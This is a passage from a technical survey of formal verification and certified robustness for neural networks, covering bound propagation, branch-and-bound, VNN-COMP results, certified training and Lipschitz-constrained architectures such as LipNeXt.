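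Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, as Brau and colleagues recount. An adversarial example is easy to check once somebody has found it, but finding one can be as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check. The best-known problem of this kind is satisfiability, which asks whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe test networks that encode such formulas. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, where 1 means true. The condition "a or b or not c", for example, can become the unit

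relu(1 − a − b − (1 − c)),

which outputs 1 if the condition is false and 0 if it is true. Adding up one such unit for every condition counts the false ones. To rule out values between 0 and 1, the network also computes

relu(a) − relu(2a − 1)

for each variable, which is zero only when a is exactly 0 or 1. Some input makes both totals zero only if the formula can be true. A fast method for verifying every ReLU network would therefore also solve every satisfiability problem quickly, and all known methods for those can take exponential time. This is a statement about the worst case, and many particular networks are much easier.

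### Interval bound propagation

The cheapest incomplete method is interval bound propagation, which calculates a range for every unit, one layer at a time. Suppose the inputs to a layer have ranges with centres c and half-widths r. For a linear layer with weights W and biases b,

new centres = W × c + b

new half-widths = |W| × r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. At a ReLU, the method applies the function to both ends of the range. It repeats these steps until it reaches the class scores.

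Take two inputs that each lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and a network that computes the margin

relu(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5) − relu(x₁ − x₂).

1. The input to the left-hand unit has centre 0.5 and half-width 0.2, so it lies between 0.3 and 0.7. The input to the right-hand unit lies between −0.2 and 0.2.
2. After the ReLUs, the ranges are 0.3 to 0.7 and 0 to 0.2.
3. The margin is therefore at least 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, which certifies the answer.

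The true minimum is 0.3. The left-hand unit is lowest when both inputs are 0.4, and the right-hand unit is then zero, not 0.2. Interval bounds ignore such connections between units. An even simpler case is

relu(x + 1) − relu(x)

for x between 0 and 1. The result is always 1, but the method subtracts a range of 0 to 1 from a range of 1 to 2 and returns 0 to 2. In a deep network, the excess builds up from layer to layer.

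Interval bounds are exact if each input pushes the output in the same direction along every path through the network. They become loose when an input's effects along different paths cancel, as they do for x here. The looseness depends on how a network computes a function, not only on the function. A network that outputs the constant 1 computes the same function as the example, and its interval bounds are exact. Training can therefore favour networks with tight interval bounds.

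### Linear relaxation

A verifier can track these connections by bounding each unit with straight lines instead of fixed numbers. In the example with x between 0 and 1, both units are always on, so their bounds are x + 1 and x respectively, and their difference is exactly 1.

A unit that the attacker can switch on or off needs an approximation. If its input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

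α × z ≤ relu(z) ≤ u × (z − l) / (u − l)

for any α between 0 and 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph over this range. The verifier substitutes such lines layer by layer until it has a linear function of the inputs, whose lowest value is easy to find. This is the basis of CROWN, a method from 2018. A later version, α-CROWN, also adjusts the slopes α to get the best final bound.

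Suppose x lies between −1 and 1 and the margin is

0.6 + relu(x) − relu(x + 0.5).

Its true minimum is 0.1, so the answer is robust. Interval bounds give only 0.6 + 0 − 1.5 = −0.9. For the linear bound, relu(x) is at least αx, and relu(x + 0.5) is at most 0.75 × (x + 1). The margin is therefore at least

0.6 + αx − 0.75x − 0.75.

The best choice is α = 0.75, which cancels x and leaves a bound of −0.15. This is much tighter than −0.9 but still below zero, so the verifier has to return "unknown".

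### Branch-and-bound

A verifier can settle such a case by splitting it in two at x = 0. If x is at least 0, both units are on, and the margin is 0.6 + x − (x + 0.5) = 0.1. If x is at most 0, the unit relu(x) is off. The input to the other unit now lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so its upper line is 0.5 × (x + 1), which is at most 0.5. The margin is again at least 0.1. Since the margin is positive in both halves, the answer is robust.

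Branch-and-bound repeats this procedure. It calculates bounds, discards the cases it has proved, and splits the rest. Each split fixes one unit as on or off, and once all units are fixed the network is linear, so the search must end. This makes the method complete for ReLU networks. In the worst case it must examine exponentially many combinations, but good bounds can rule out large groups of them early. For problems with few inputs, some verifiers split the input ranges instead of the units. Verifiers also commonly run an attack before attempting a proof, since a single adversarial example disproves robustness.

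### What verifiers can do now

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, or VNN-COMP, has compared verifiers every year since 2020. Each case has a network, a property to check and a time limit, and all tools run on hardware of equal cost. In the 2026 competition, 13 tools attempted up to 3,373 cases in the main track. α,β-CROWN, which combines linear relaxation with branch-and-bound on graphics processors, came first and solved 3,164 cases, or 94%. It proved the property in 1,982 of them and found a counterexample in 1,182. Vibecheck solved 92%, PyRAT 79% and NeuralSAT 78%. Vibecheck's developers had the AI coding tool Claude Code write it over two months.

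α,β-CROWN had also won in 2025, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. It solved 2,575 cases that year, ahead of NeuralSAT with 2,437. The totals for the two years are not comparable because the organisers changed the set of problems.

The overall share for 2026 hides large differences between kinds of network. These are some of α,β-CROWN's results:

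| Networks | Parameters | Time limit per case | Property proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 image networks | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
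| Traffic-sign networks with binary weights | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 480 seconds | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG-16, an ImageNet network | 138 million | about 20 minutes | 18 | 0 | 0 |

When researchers first tried to verify the collision-avoidance networks, some cases took days and others never finished. Three tools now solve all 186 cases within two minutes each. Branching matters a great deal for these networks. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that uses linear relaxation without branching, proved only 54 of the 139 true properties.

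A network's size alone does not reliably predict how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 has about two thousand times as many parameters as the vision transformers, but in some of its cases the attacker can change only one pixel. Although the transformers have only two or three layers and classify only about 60% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, α,β-CROWN left 77 of their 200 cases unsolved at a limit of 1/255. The organisers of that test had removed the easiest images, so the networks look harder to verify than they are on average.

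The sentence classifiers make up almost a third of the cases and raise the overall share. They are also the part of the competition closest to language models. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network then sorts the lists into two classes, for example to recognise when a user asks whether a chatbot is human. The researchers rewrote each sentence in several ways that kept its meaning and drew a box around the resulting points. A proof covers every point in the box but not rewordings that fall outside it, and it applies only to the small network, not to the language model.

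### Errors in the tools

A verifier can have bugs. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but the competition has no way to check a tool's report that none exists. A false proof goes unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample. Ladner and colleagues therefore hope to eventually require proofs that a separate program can check.

In 2026 the organisers recorded 955 wrong or unsupported answers from Agate, whose developer blames a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples. The other tools gave 180 in total, including 94 from NeuralSAT, 58 from nnenum and one from α,β-CROWN. Vibecheck and PyRAT gave none. In 2025 the total was 62 or 495, depending on how strictly the organisers checked counterexamples, some of which worked on one computer but not on another because of rounding. Most of those errors came from SobolBox, which samples a network's outputs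 and can report a proof without having a sound bound.

α,β-CROWN's error was on a set of problems designed to catch false proofs, with hidden counterexamples that ordinary attacks rarely find. Other sets cannot reveal such mistakes. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer cases, while α,β-CROWN managed 123. But the organisers of that test had already removed nearly all images with adversarial examples, so a tool that always answered "robust" would have done just as well. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other problems, so its perfect score is weak evidence of better verification.

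### Certified training

Verifiers have little success proving the robustness of networks trained only to resist attacks. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) adversarially trained a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network that reached 72.41% accuracy under AutoAttack at 2/255. They ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on the first ten test images for up to 1,000 seconds each, and it proved robustness for none of them.

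Certified training makes proofs easier by including the verifier's bounds in the training loss. In adversarial training, an attack estimates the worst-case loss from below. Certified training calculates a bound from above:

loss under an attack ≤ worst-case loss ≤ loss calculated from the bounds.

The original method of this kind uses interval bounds. It takes the lowest possible lead of the correct class over each other class, calculates the loss as if all these leads occurred at once, and adjusts the parameters to reduce it. The bounds are so loose at the start of training that ε has to start small and increase gradually. A network trained this way learns to keep its interval bounds tight, but becomes less accurate as a result.

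Methods that mix interval bounds with attacks do better. Suppose a network has two classes, and its loss for a margin m is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ). For some image the true worst margin is 0.3, an attack finds 0.4, and interval bounds give −0.5. The three losses are

under the attack: 0.51

true worst case: 0.55

from interval bounds: 0.97.

Weighting the attack at 0.9 and the bounds at 0.1 gives an average of 0.56, very close to the true value. Training on the attack alone would leave the bounds loose, and training on the bounds alone would heavily penalise the network for errors that no attacker can cause. The average is not a guaranteed upper bound on the loss, but this does not affect the final certificates, because a sound verifier checks the finished network separately.

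MTL-IBP uses this kind of average. SABR instead finds an adversarial example and calculates interval bounds for a small box around it, not for the whole permitted set. AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, replaces the attack loss with a comparison to an adversarially trained "teacher" network. The new network is trained to give nearly the same probabilities on attacked images as the teacher gives on clean ones, while the interval loss keeps its bounds tight.

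On Tiny ImageNet, Melis and colleagues lowered the weight on the interval bounds from 0.05 to 0.0005. Clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack rose throughout. Certified accuracy rose at first, then fell sharply once the weight was too small to keep the bounds tight.

### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10

The table gives recent results for seven-layer ReLU networks. CC-Dist, from *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), also learns from an adversarially trained teacher, but copies the teacher's internal features instead of its probabilities. The last row describes networks that the organisers of VNN-COMP 2026 used as test problems.

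| Training | Clean, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds only | 67.49% | 55.99% | 48.51% | 35.28% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 64.41% | 54.28% | 35.41% |
| CC-Dist | 81.55% | 64.60% | 55.13% | 35.52% |
| AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.08% | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| MTL-IBP, VNN-COMP networks | 83.54% | 66.04% | 57.19% | 35.49% |

At 2/255, mixing attacks into training raised both clean and certified accuracy by around ten points. Zhang and Sun give the best certified accuracy in 2017 as 53.89%, so a certified accuracy of 66.04% continues a slow improvement and is close to their disputed ceiling of 67.49%. At 8/255, the newer methods improved clean accuracy but hardly changed certified accuracy.

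Part of the apparent progress comes from better tuning. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) gave each method 300 trials with different training settings and compared the best combinations of clean and certified accuracy. SABR, introduced in 2023, reached 81.96% clean and 64.11% certified accuracy at 2/255, similar to CC-Dist. At 8/255, all the methods, including training on interval bounds alone, performed about equally well. Kaulen and colleagues concluded that progress at this larger limit has stalled.

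They also found that researchers commonly choose training settings by their results on the test images, which inflates the published figures. Every method did worse on the test images when its settings were chosen on separate images. Differences of half a point between methods, like those in the table, are therefore weak evidence that one is better.

At 2/255, certified accuracy also depends on the verifier. α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 6.58% of test images for the network with 66.04% certified accuracy, so that network's true robust accuracy could be as high as 72.62%. A wider version has higher clean accuracy (85.37%) but only 60.28% certified accuracy. The verifier left 14.33% of images undecided for the wider network, so it might be the more robust of the two. A faster verifier could raise both networks' certified accuracy.

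At 8/255 these networks are not very robust, and a better verifier would hardly raise their certified accuracy. For the network with 35.49% certified accuracy, only 1.34% of images were undecided. The AD-CERT network has a certified accuracy of 35.84% and an accuracy under AutoAttack of 36.69%, so its robust accuracy on the test images is known to within a percentage point.

Longer time limits also bring diminishing returns. Kaulen and colleagues spent 1,311 hours verifying their best MTL-IBP networks for 2/255 with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Cutting the limit to 100 seconds reduced this to 208 hours and left the same networks on the Pareto front.

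### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

According to Melis and colleagues, methods that train on linear relaxations have consistently done worse than those that use interval bounds. This is unexpected, because linear relaxations are tighter and loose bounds exaggerate the worst-case loss. Melis and colleagues cite two explanations for this result.

Jovanović and colleagues argue that tighter relaxations can make the loss change abruptly, which makes it harder to minimise. In the original CROWN method, for example, the lower line for a ReLU has slope 1 if u is larger than the magnitude of l, and slope 0 otherwise. If a unit's input ranges from −1 to 0.99, the slope is 0 and the unit's lower bound is 0. If a tiny change in the weights raises the upper limit to 1.01, the slope becomes 1 and the lower bound drops to −1. Gradient descent uses the gradient to estimate the effect of small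 changes in the weights, and the gradient does not capture this kind of jump. Interval bounds have no such jumps.

According to Mao and colleagues, training on interval bounds produces networks whose interval bounds are close to the true ranges, while training on other relaxations does not. A bound that is loose for an arbitrary network can therefore be fairly tight for a network trained with it.

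CROWN-IBP, which calculates interval bounds for the inner layers and a linear relaxation for the final scores, is an important exception to this pattern. With the tuning of Kaulen and colleagues, it reached 76.33% clean and 60.94% certified accuracy at 2/255, compared with 69.18% and 55.99% for interval bounds alone. The best settings kept some weight on the linear relaxation at 2/255 but almost none at 8/255. Poor tuning may therefore explain some of the earlier disadvantage of tighter bounds, at least at small limits.

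### The loss of clean accuracy

Certified training costs more clean accuracy than adversarial training does. The fairest comparison is between AD-CERT networks and their teachers, which have the same architecture:

| CIFAR-10 limit | Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Teacher | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |
| 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
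| 8/255 | Teacher | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
| 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

The zeros are estimates based on ten images. At 8/255, making the network's robustness provable lowered clean accuracy by nearly 20 points and accuracy under attack by about five. The larger limit is harder because the input ranges are four times as wide, so many more units can switch on or off and the interval bounds grow faster. To keep the bounds tight, training has to limit how strongly the network responds to its input, which also limits how well it can distinguish between classes.

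The gap to the best adversarially trained models is much larger. At 8/255, the transformer of Wu and colleagues is 42 points more accurate than AD-CERT on clean images and 38 points more accurate under AutoAttack. Certified training accounts for only part of that gap, because the transformer is far larger and was also trained on generated images, while the AD-CERT network used only the standard training set.

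At 8/255, SortNet, which has a small Lipschitz constant built into its design, certifies more accuracy than methods based on interval bounds. It reaches 40.39% certified accuracy and 54.84% clean accuracy. Its certified accuracy is 4.5 points higher than AD-CERT's, and its clean accuracy is slightly higher. At 2/255, however, SortNet's certified accuracy is 56.94%, about eight points below AD-CERT's.

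## Networks with a built-in Lipschitz bound

SortNet belongs to a family of networks whose design bounds their Lipschitz constant, the most they can magnify a change in the input. Because of this bound, one run of the network on an image gives both an answer and a certificate, without a separate verifier. Most of these networks have a constant of at most 1 and certify robustness to ℓ2 changes, whereas the SortNet results above were for ℓ∞ changes.

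### From margin to certificate

If a network has a Lipschitz constant of at most L and answers with a margin of m, the certified radius for ℓ2 changes is

m / (√2 × L),

because a change of length r can lower the margin by at most √2 × L × r.

With a margin of 0.4 and a Lipschitz constant of 1, the radius is 0.4 / 1.414 ≈ 0.283. Researchers usually report certified accuracy at radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, or about 0.141, 0.282 and 0.424. The certificate covers 36/255 and barely covers 72/255, but 108/255 would require a margin of 0.6.

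These radii are small. If an attacker spreads an ℓ2 change of 36/255 evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, each colour value moves by about two-thirds of one brightness step. RobustBench's ℓ2 limit of 0.5 is more than three times as large. An ℓ2 certificate would need a radius of 1.74 to cover every ℓ∞ change of up to 8/255.

A large margin shows little about a network's robustness unless its Lipschitz constant is known. Brau and colleagues compared an ordinary image network with a 1-Lipschitz network (one whose constant is at most 1) on the same CIFAR-10 photograph. The ordinary network's margin was 10.2 but fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07 from the photograph. The 1-Lipschitz network had a certified radius of about 0.24.

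### Why multiplying layer bounds is usually loose

Computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, but multiplying the constants of its layers gives an upper bound. For a linear layer, the constant is the largest factor by which its weight matrix stretches any input.

Suppose one layer doubles the first of two numbers and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a Lipschitz constant of 2, so the product of their constants is 4, but together they leave the input unchanged, so their true constant is 1. For ten such pairs the product exceeds a million, and a radius certified from it is about a million times too small. Delattre and Cao (2025), in *Robust Certificates for Neural Networks*, describe a 110-layer linear network whose true constant is about 235, while the product is about 10 billion.

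Spectral normalisation divides each weight matrix by its largest stretching factor. This brings the product of the factors down to 1, but the product is still not a tight bound. In the example, each layer would then leave one number unchanged and divide the other by four, so each pair of layers would shrink every input to a quarter of its size. After ten pairs, the margins would be about a million times smaller.

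Orthogonal layers avoid this. An orthogonal matrix W satisfies WᵀW = I, where I is the identity matrix, so it rotates or reflects its input without changing any distance. A chain of orthogonal layers also preserves every distance, so the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants, which is 1, is the exact Lipschitz constant of the chain.

### Ways to build the layers

Designers can impose the constraint through the loss, the weights or the training algorithm. Parseval networks (2017) are trained with a loss penalty that grows as WᵀW departs from I. This method is simple, but the trained matrices are only nearly orthogonal, so the Lipschitz bound is not strict.

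Most later designs compute the weights from free parameters with a formula that always gives a valid layer. In two dimensions, the matrix with rows (cos a, −sin a) and (sin a, cos a) is a rotation for every value of the single free parameter a. For larger layers, the matrix exponential of any matrix A with Aᵀ = −A is orthogonal, and so is the Cayley transform, (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.

Convolutions, which apply the same small filter at every position in an image, are harder to constrain. SOC uses the first terms of a series to approximate the exponential of a convolution. The Cayley method and BRO, which uses reflections, convert the image into spatial frequencies, where a convolution becomes a separate matrix multiplication for each frequency. Both approaches add computation to every layer.

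Other designs give up exact orthogonality. Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, rescale the weights of any linear layer, including a convolution, so that its constant is at most 1. Training then brings these AOL layers close to orthogonal. CPL layers start from the input and subtract a correction:

x − 2Wᵀ relu(Wx + b) / ‖W‖²,

where ‖W‖ is the largest stretching factor. With one input, W = 1 and b = 0, this equals −|x|, whose slope is always 1 or −1. SLL, from *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023), is a related layer with a different rescaling.

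In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) compare published CIFAR-10 results for networks trained without generated images. The networks include LiResNet, which estimates each block's Lipschitz constant and penalises large values, and LipNeXt, which the paper introduces.

| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
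| Cayley | 21 million | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
| SOC | 27 million | 76.3% | 62.6% | 48.7% | 36.0% |
| CPL | 236 million | 78.5% | 64.4% | 48.0% | 33.0% |
| AOL | 136 million | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| SLL | 236 million | 73.3% | 64.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% |
| LiResNet | 83 million | 81.0% | 69.8% | 56.3% | 42.9% |
| BRONet | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
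| LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |

The type of layer probably explains little of this variation. When all the networks were trained with generated images, those using seven earlier kinds of layer, including Cayley, SOC, SLL and BRO, reached between 76.4% and 78.3% at 36/255. The Cayley network scored 16 points higher than in the table, though it was also larger.

### Activations

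A ReLU never magnifies a difference, so it keeps the Lipschitz constant at 1, but it can erase differences, as when it turns both −3 and −1 into 0. Over many layers this shrinks the margins, as non-orthogonal weights do.

Lipschitz networks therefore often use activations that preserve length. GroupSort sorts the values within small groups. With groups of two it is called MinMax, and it turns (1, 3) into (3, 1). Sorting only rearranges the values, so the vector's length stays the same. Cem Anil and colleagues proved that GroupSort networks with suitably constrained weights can approximate any Lipschitz function with a single output. According to Brau and colleagues, nobody has proved this for functions with several outputs, such as a list of class scores. ReLU networks can also approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output, but the known proof needs layers that add their input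 to their output, as CPL does.

LipNeXt takes the absolute value of some channels (the separate lists of values that a layer computes) and leaves the others unchanged. MinMax is a special case, with a rotation before and after. For example, rotating (1, 3) gives the difference, −2, and the sum, 4, both divided by √2. Taking the absolute value of the difference and rotating back gives (3, 1). On CIFAR-10, the choice of activation changed certified accuracy by at most one percentage point at any of the three radii tested.

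### The obstacle of attention

Attention, the operation transformers use to combine information from different parts of an input, has no finite Lipschitz constant. It computes a weighted average of the parts, called tokens, and the weights depend on products of the tokens.

Suppose a token with value q attends to two others with values t and −t. With the usual exponential weights, the output is t × tanh(q × t). If t = 10, raising q from 0 to 0.01 changes the output by about 1, a magnification of 100. If t = 100, the same change in q changes the output by about 76, a magnification of 7,600. The magnification grows without limit as t increases, so no single Lipschitz constant holds for every t.

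One remedy bases the attention weights on the distance between tokens instead of their product. This makes attention Lipschitz, but Delattre and Cao point out that the bound grows slightly faster than the number of tokens, and call it vacuous for inputs with thousands of tokens. LipsFormer replaces the products with a scaled measure of the angle between tokens, and the usual normalisation layers with alternatives. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) lists further attempts, including LipShiFT, a certifiable vision transformer based on shifts, and a 1-Lipschitz form of self-attention. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

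### Training for large margins

A 1-Lipschitz network's certificates can be correct but all close to zero, so training has to enlarge the margins. The usual method subtracts an offset from the correct class's score, then divides all the scores by a temperature T before computing the ordinary loss. With an offset of 0.2, for example, an image counts as correct during training only if its margin exceeds 0.2, which is enough to certify it at a radius of 36/255.

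The temperature determines which images training concentrates on. For two classes and no offset, the loss at margin m is ln(1 + e^(−m/T)), where m is negative if the answer is wrong. When T = 1, a correctly classified image with m = 0.3 has 74% as much influence on the next training step as a misclassified one with m = −0.3. When T = 0.1, it has only 5% as much. A low temperature therefore concentrates training on mistakes, while a high one also enlarges the margins of images the network already gets right.

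Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021), in *Pay attention to your loss*, studied the extreme case of a very high temperature, where training maximises the average certified radius, counting radii for wrong answers as negative. They proved that the resulting classifier can be wrong almost half the time, even on two classes that do not overlap.

Dividing the scores by T also divides the Lipschitz constant by T, so a designer can vary either T or the constant. In *LiST*, Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) trained the same CIFAR-10 architecture with different values of L. They tested it with AutoAttack, limiting perturbations to an ℓ2 norm of 0.5.

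| L | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack, 0.5 | Certified, 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.14% | 47.45% | 55.89% |
| 4 | 78.17% | 51.80% | 62.12% |
| 16 | 85.49% | 46.14% | 47.20% |
| 32 | 86.73% | 41.93% | 30.83% |
| 128 | 88.55% | 32.76% | 0.77% |

Raising L from 1 to 4 improved all three measures, so the network with L = 1 was underfitting. Above 4, clean accuracy kept rising but the other two measures fell.

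Certified accuracy fell much further than accuracy under attack. With L = 128, a certificate at 36/255 needs a margin of about 25.6, but the loss is already below 0.0001 at a margin of 10, so increasing the margin further would barely reduce it. Many of these images are probably robust at 36/255, since about a third withstand AutoAttack at 0.5, but their margins are too small to certify this.

LiST adjusts the Lipschitz bound L during training until the network's confidence matches its accuracy. On CIFAR-10, L settled near 35, with 86.59% clean and 34.52% certified accuracy. Adding an offset lowered clean accuracy to 76.93% and raised certified accuracy to 63.06%. Well-calibrated confidence alone therefore does not produce good certificates.

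### LipNeXt

Until recently, most Lipschitz networks had at most 32 million parameters, and gains from larger ones soon levelled off. LipNeXt, published in January 2026, avoids extra computation by removing convolutions and the formulas that produce orthogonal weights.

Ordinary gradient descent adds a small matrix to the weights, and the result is generally no longer orthogonal. LipNeXt instead multiplies the weights by a small rotation:

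new W = W × exp(Δ), with Δᵀ = −Δ.

The product of two orthogonal matrices is orthogonal, so training moves along the set of orthogonal matrices (the orthogonal manifold). Computing the matrix exponential exactly would be slow, but large networks train with small steps, for which I + Δ + ½Δ² is a close approximation. LipNeXt adds more terms for larger steps.

In two dimensions, approximating a rotation of 0.03 radians this way stretches the input by about one part in ten million. These errors accumulate, so at the end of each pass through the data LipNeXt replaces every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one. It also periodically returns to an earlier set of weights and applies only half of the rotation accumulated since then, which steadies training. Leaving out either step lowered certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by between 0.6 and 1.6 points, depending on the radius.

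The network also has to combine information from neighbouring pixels. Hu and colleagues proved that a filter applied to a single channel, with the image's edges wrapped around, preserves all distances only if it has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Averaging neighbouring pixels fails, for example, because it turns the stripes 1, −1, 1, −1 into zeros. A filter with one such entry can only shift the image and flip its sign, so LipNeXt uses shifts.

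Each block of the network works as follows:

1. It adds a learned value for each position, so that later layers can tell positions apart.
2. It mixes the channels with an orthogonal matrix R.
3. It shifts a quarter of the channels by one pixel, split equally between up, down, left and right.
4. It undoes the mixing with Rᵀ, applies another orthogonal matrix and adds a constant to each channel.
5. It takes the absolute value of three-quarters of the channels.

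The shifts move information one pixel per block, so deeper layers combine larger areas. Removing the shifts lowered certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255 from 73.2% to 53.6%. Shifting every channel lowered it from 73.2% to 67.4%, possibly because the network lost information about where features had been.

These operations also run well in low-precision arithmetic. On the same hardware, a LipNeXt with a billion parameters took 8.9 minutes per pass through ImageNet, compared with 10.5 minutes for a BRONet with 86 million.

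### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

A LipNeXt with 512 million parameters, trained with generated images, reached 92.7% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Its certified accuracy was 81.7% at a radius of 36/255, 68.6% at 72/255 and 55.8% at 108/255. The best earlier network in the comparison, which had BRO layers and 68 million parameters, reached 87.2% clean accuracy and 78.3%, 67.4% and 54.5% certified accuracy at the same radii. LipNeXt's gain was 5.5 percentage points on clean images, but only 1.2 and 1.3 points at the two larger radii.

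The 81.7% is not comparable with the 66% that interval-based training certified for ℓ∞ changes of up to 2/255, because those changes can be about three times as long as the ones the 81.7% covers.

On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for radii of 36/255 and 1, so each radius has its own clean accuracy. Dashes mark combinations they give no result for.

| Network | Parameters | Clean, trained for 36/255 | Certified, 36/255 | Clean, trained for 1 | Certified, 1 |
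|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6% | 35.0% | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86 million | 49.3% | 37.6% | – | – |
| BRONet, with generated images | 86 million | 52.3% | 40.7% | – | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9% | 40.3% | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% | 41.0% | 22.4% |

Hu and colleagues report an improvement of 8 points at radius 1 and 3 points at 36/255. The 8 points come from a comparison with a much smaller LiResNet, the only earlier Lipschitz network in the table with a result at that radius. At 36/255, the largest LipNeXt is only half a point ahead of the BRONet trained with generated images, although LipNeXt used none on ImageNet and might improve with them. A radius of 1 is also less demanding than it sounds, because a perturbation of that size, spread evenly over a 224 × 224-pixel image, again changes each value by about two-thirds of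 a brightness step.

The survey by Brau and colleagues, from October 2026, describes no newer architecture. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same mathematics to detect attacks. If an attacker has changed a classifier's answer by moving an image a distance of at most ε, the new answer's margin is at most √2 × L × ε. Rejecting every image with a margin no larger than this catches every such attack, but also rejects unaltered images with small margins.

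Ordinary networks have no useful bound on L, so Zhang and colleagues estimate L near each image, and the guarantee then covers only some attacks. At ε = 0.5, one of their detectors rejected 93.6% of unaltered images on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, and 32.2% after that network was adversarially trained.

### Whether the bound itself costs accuracy

Béthune and colleagues argue, against critics, that a small Lipschitz constant does not limit what a network can represent for classification. If a network g has a constant of 1,000, then g/1,000 has a constant of 1. Dividing all the scores by the same number leaves their order unchanged, so both networks give the same answer to every input and are equally accurate and robust. A margin of 5 in g becomes 0.005 in g/1,000, which gives a certified radius of about 0.0035.

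They also proved that for practically any way of dividing inputs into two classes, some 1-Lipschitz function has exactly the same decision boundary. One such function is the signed distance to the boundary, which is positive on one side and negative on the other. Its certificates are exact, because its absolute value at each input is the length of the smallest successful attack.

The argument shows that suitable functions exist, but a network with a constraint on every layer might be unable to represent them, or training might fail to find them. Béthune and colleagues therefore trained a 1-Lipschitz network on CIFAR-100 images with random labels, and it fitted 99.96% of the labels. With a well-chosen loss, a network of 0.4 million parameters reached 88.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Béthune and colleagues attribute much of the poor accuracy in earlier work to the loss's default temperature of 1.

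Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, trained one architecture with different losses. One loss gave 93.2% clean accuracy and another gave 61.7% certified accuracy at 36/255, but none gave both. The architecture can therefore classify clean images about as well as an ordinary network of modest size, but its clean accuracy falls when it is also trained for large margins.

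Researchers still disagree about why large margins are so hard to achieve. Hu and colleagues observe that Lipschitz networks often underfit even CIFAR-100. *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (2023), an earlier paper by Prach and Lampert, likewise suggested that fitting the training data was harder than generalising from it. Their later experiments suggest that generalising is harder. After 3,000 passes through the CIFAR-10 training images, without the usual random crops and flips, one simple network had almost perfect certified accuracy on those images even at a radius of 1, but it did much worse on test images. Doubling the number of training images added about five points of certified accuracy.

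Prach and Lampert also looked for patterns in CIFAR-10 that only a fragile classifier can use. They removed the 512 directions in which the images vary most, which left about 2% of the variance. An ordinary network still reached about 85% accuracy on what remained. With only the 16 most variable directions, which hold 72% of the variance, an ordinary network fitted the training images almost perfectly but reached 43% accuracy on test images. Patterns large enough to withstand an attack therefore seem harder to generalise from, which supports the explanation from limited data.

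LipNeXt's results suggest that model size and data both matter. Without generated images, increasing it from 64 to 256 million parameters raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 by 2 points but lowered it at 108/255 by 2.6. Hu and colleagues attribute such losses to robust overfitting, and generated images let the larger networks improve at every radius. On ImageNet, which has far more training images, larger networks improved without generated ones. To test this more closely, Hu and colleagues trained 32-layer networks of different widths on 400 ImageNet classes and certified them at a radius of 1:

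| Width | 1,024 | 1,456 | 2,048 | 2,896 | 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 40.5% | 43.5% | 45.8% | 48.5% | 51.7% |
| Certified accuracy | 22.9% | 24.5% | 26.2% | 28.2% | 30.0% |

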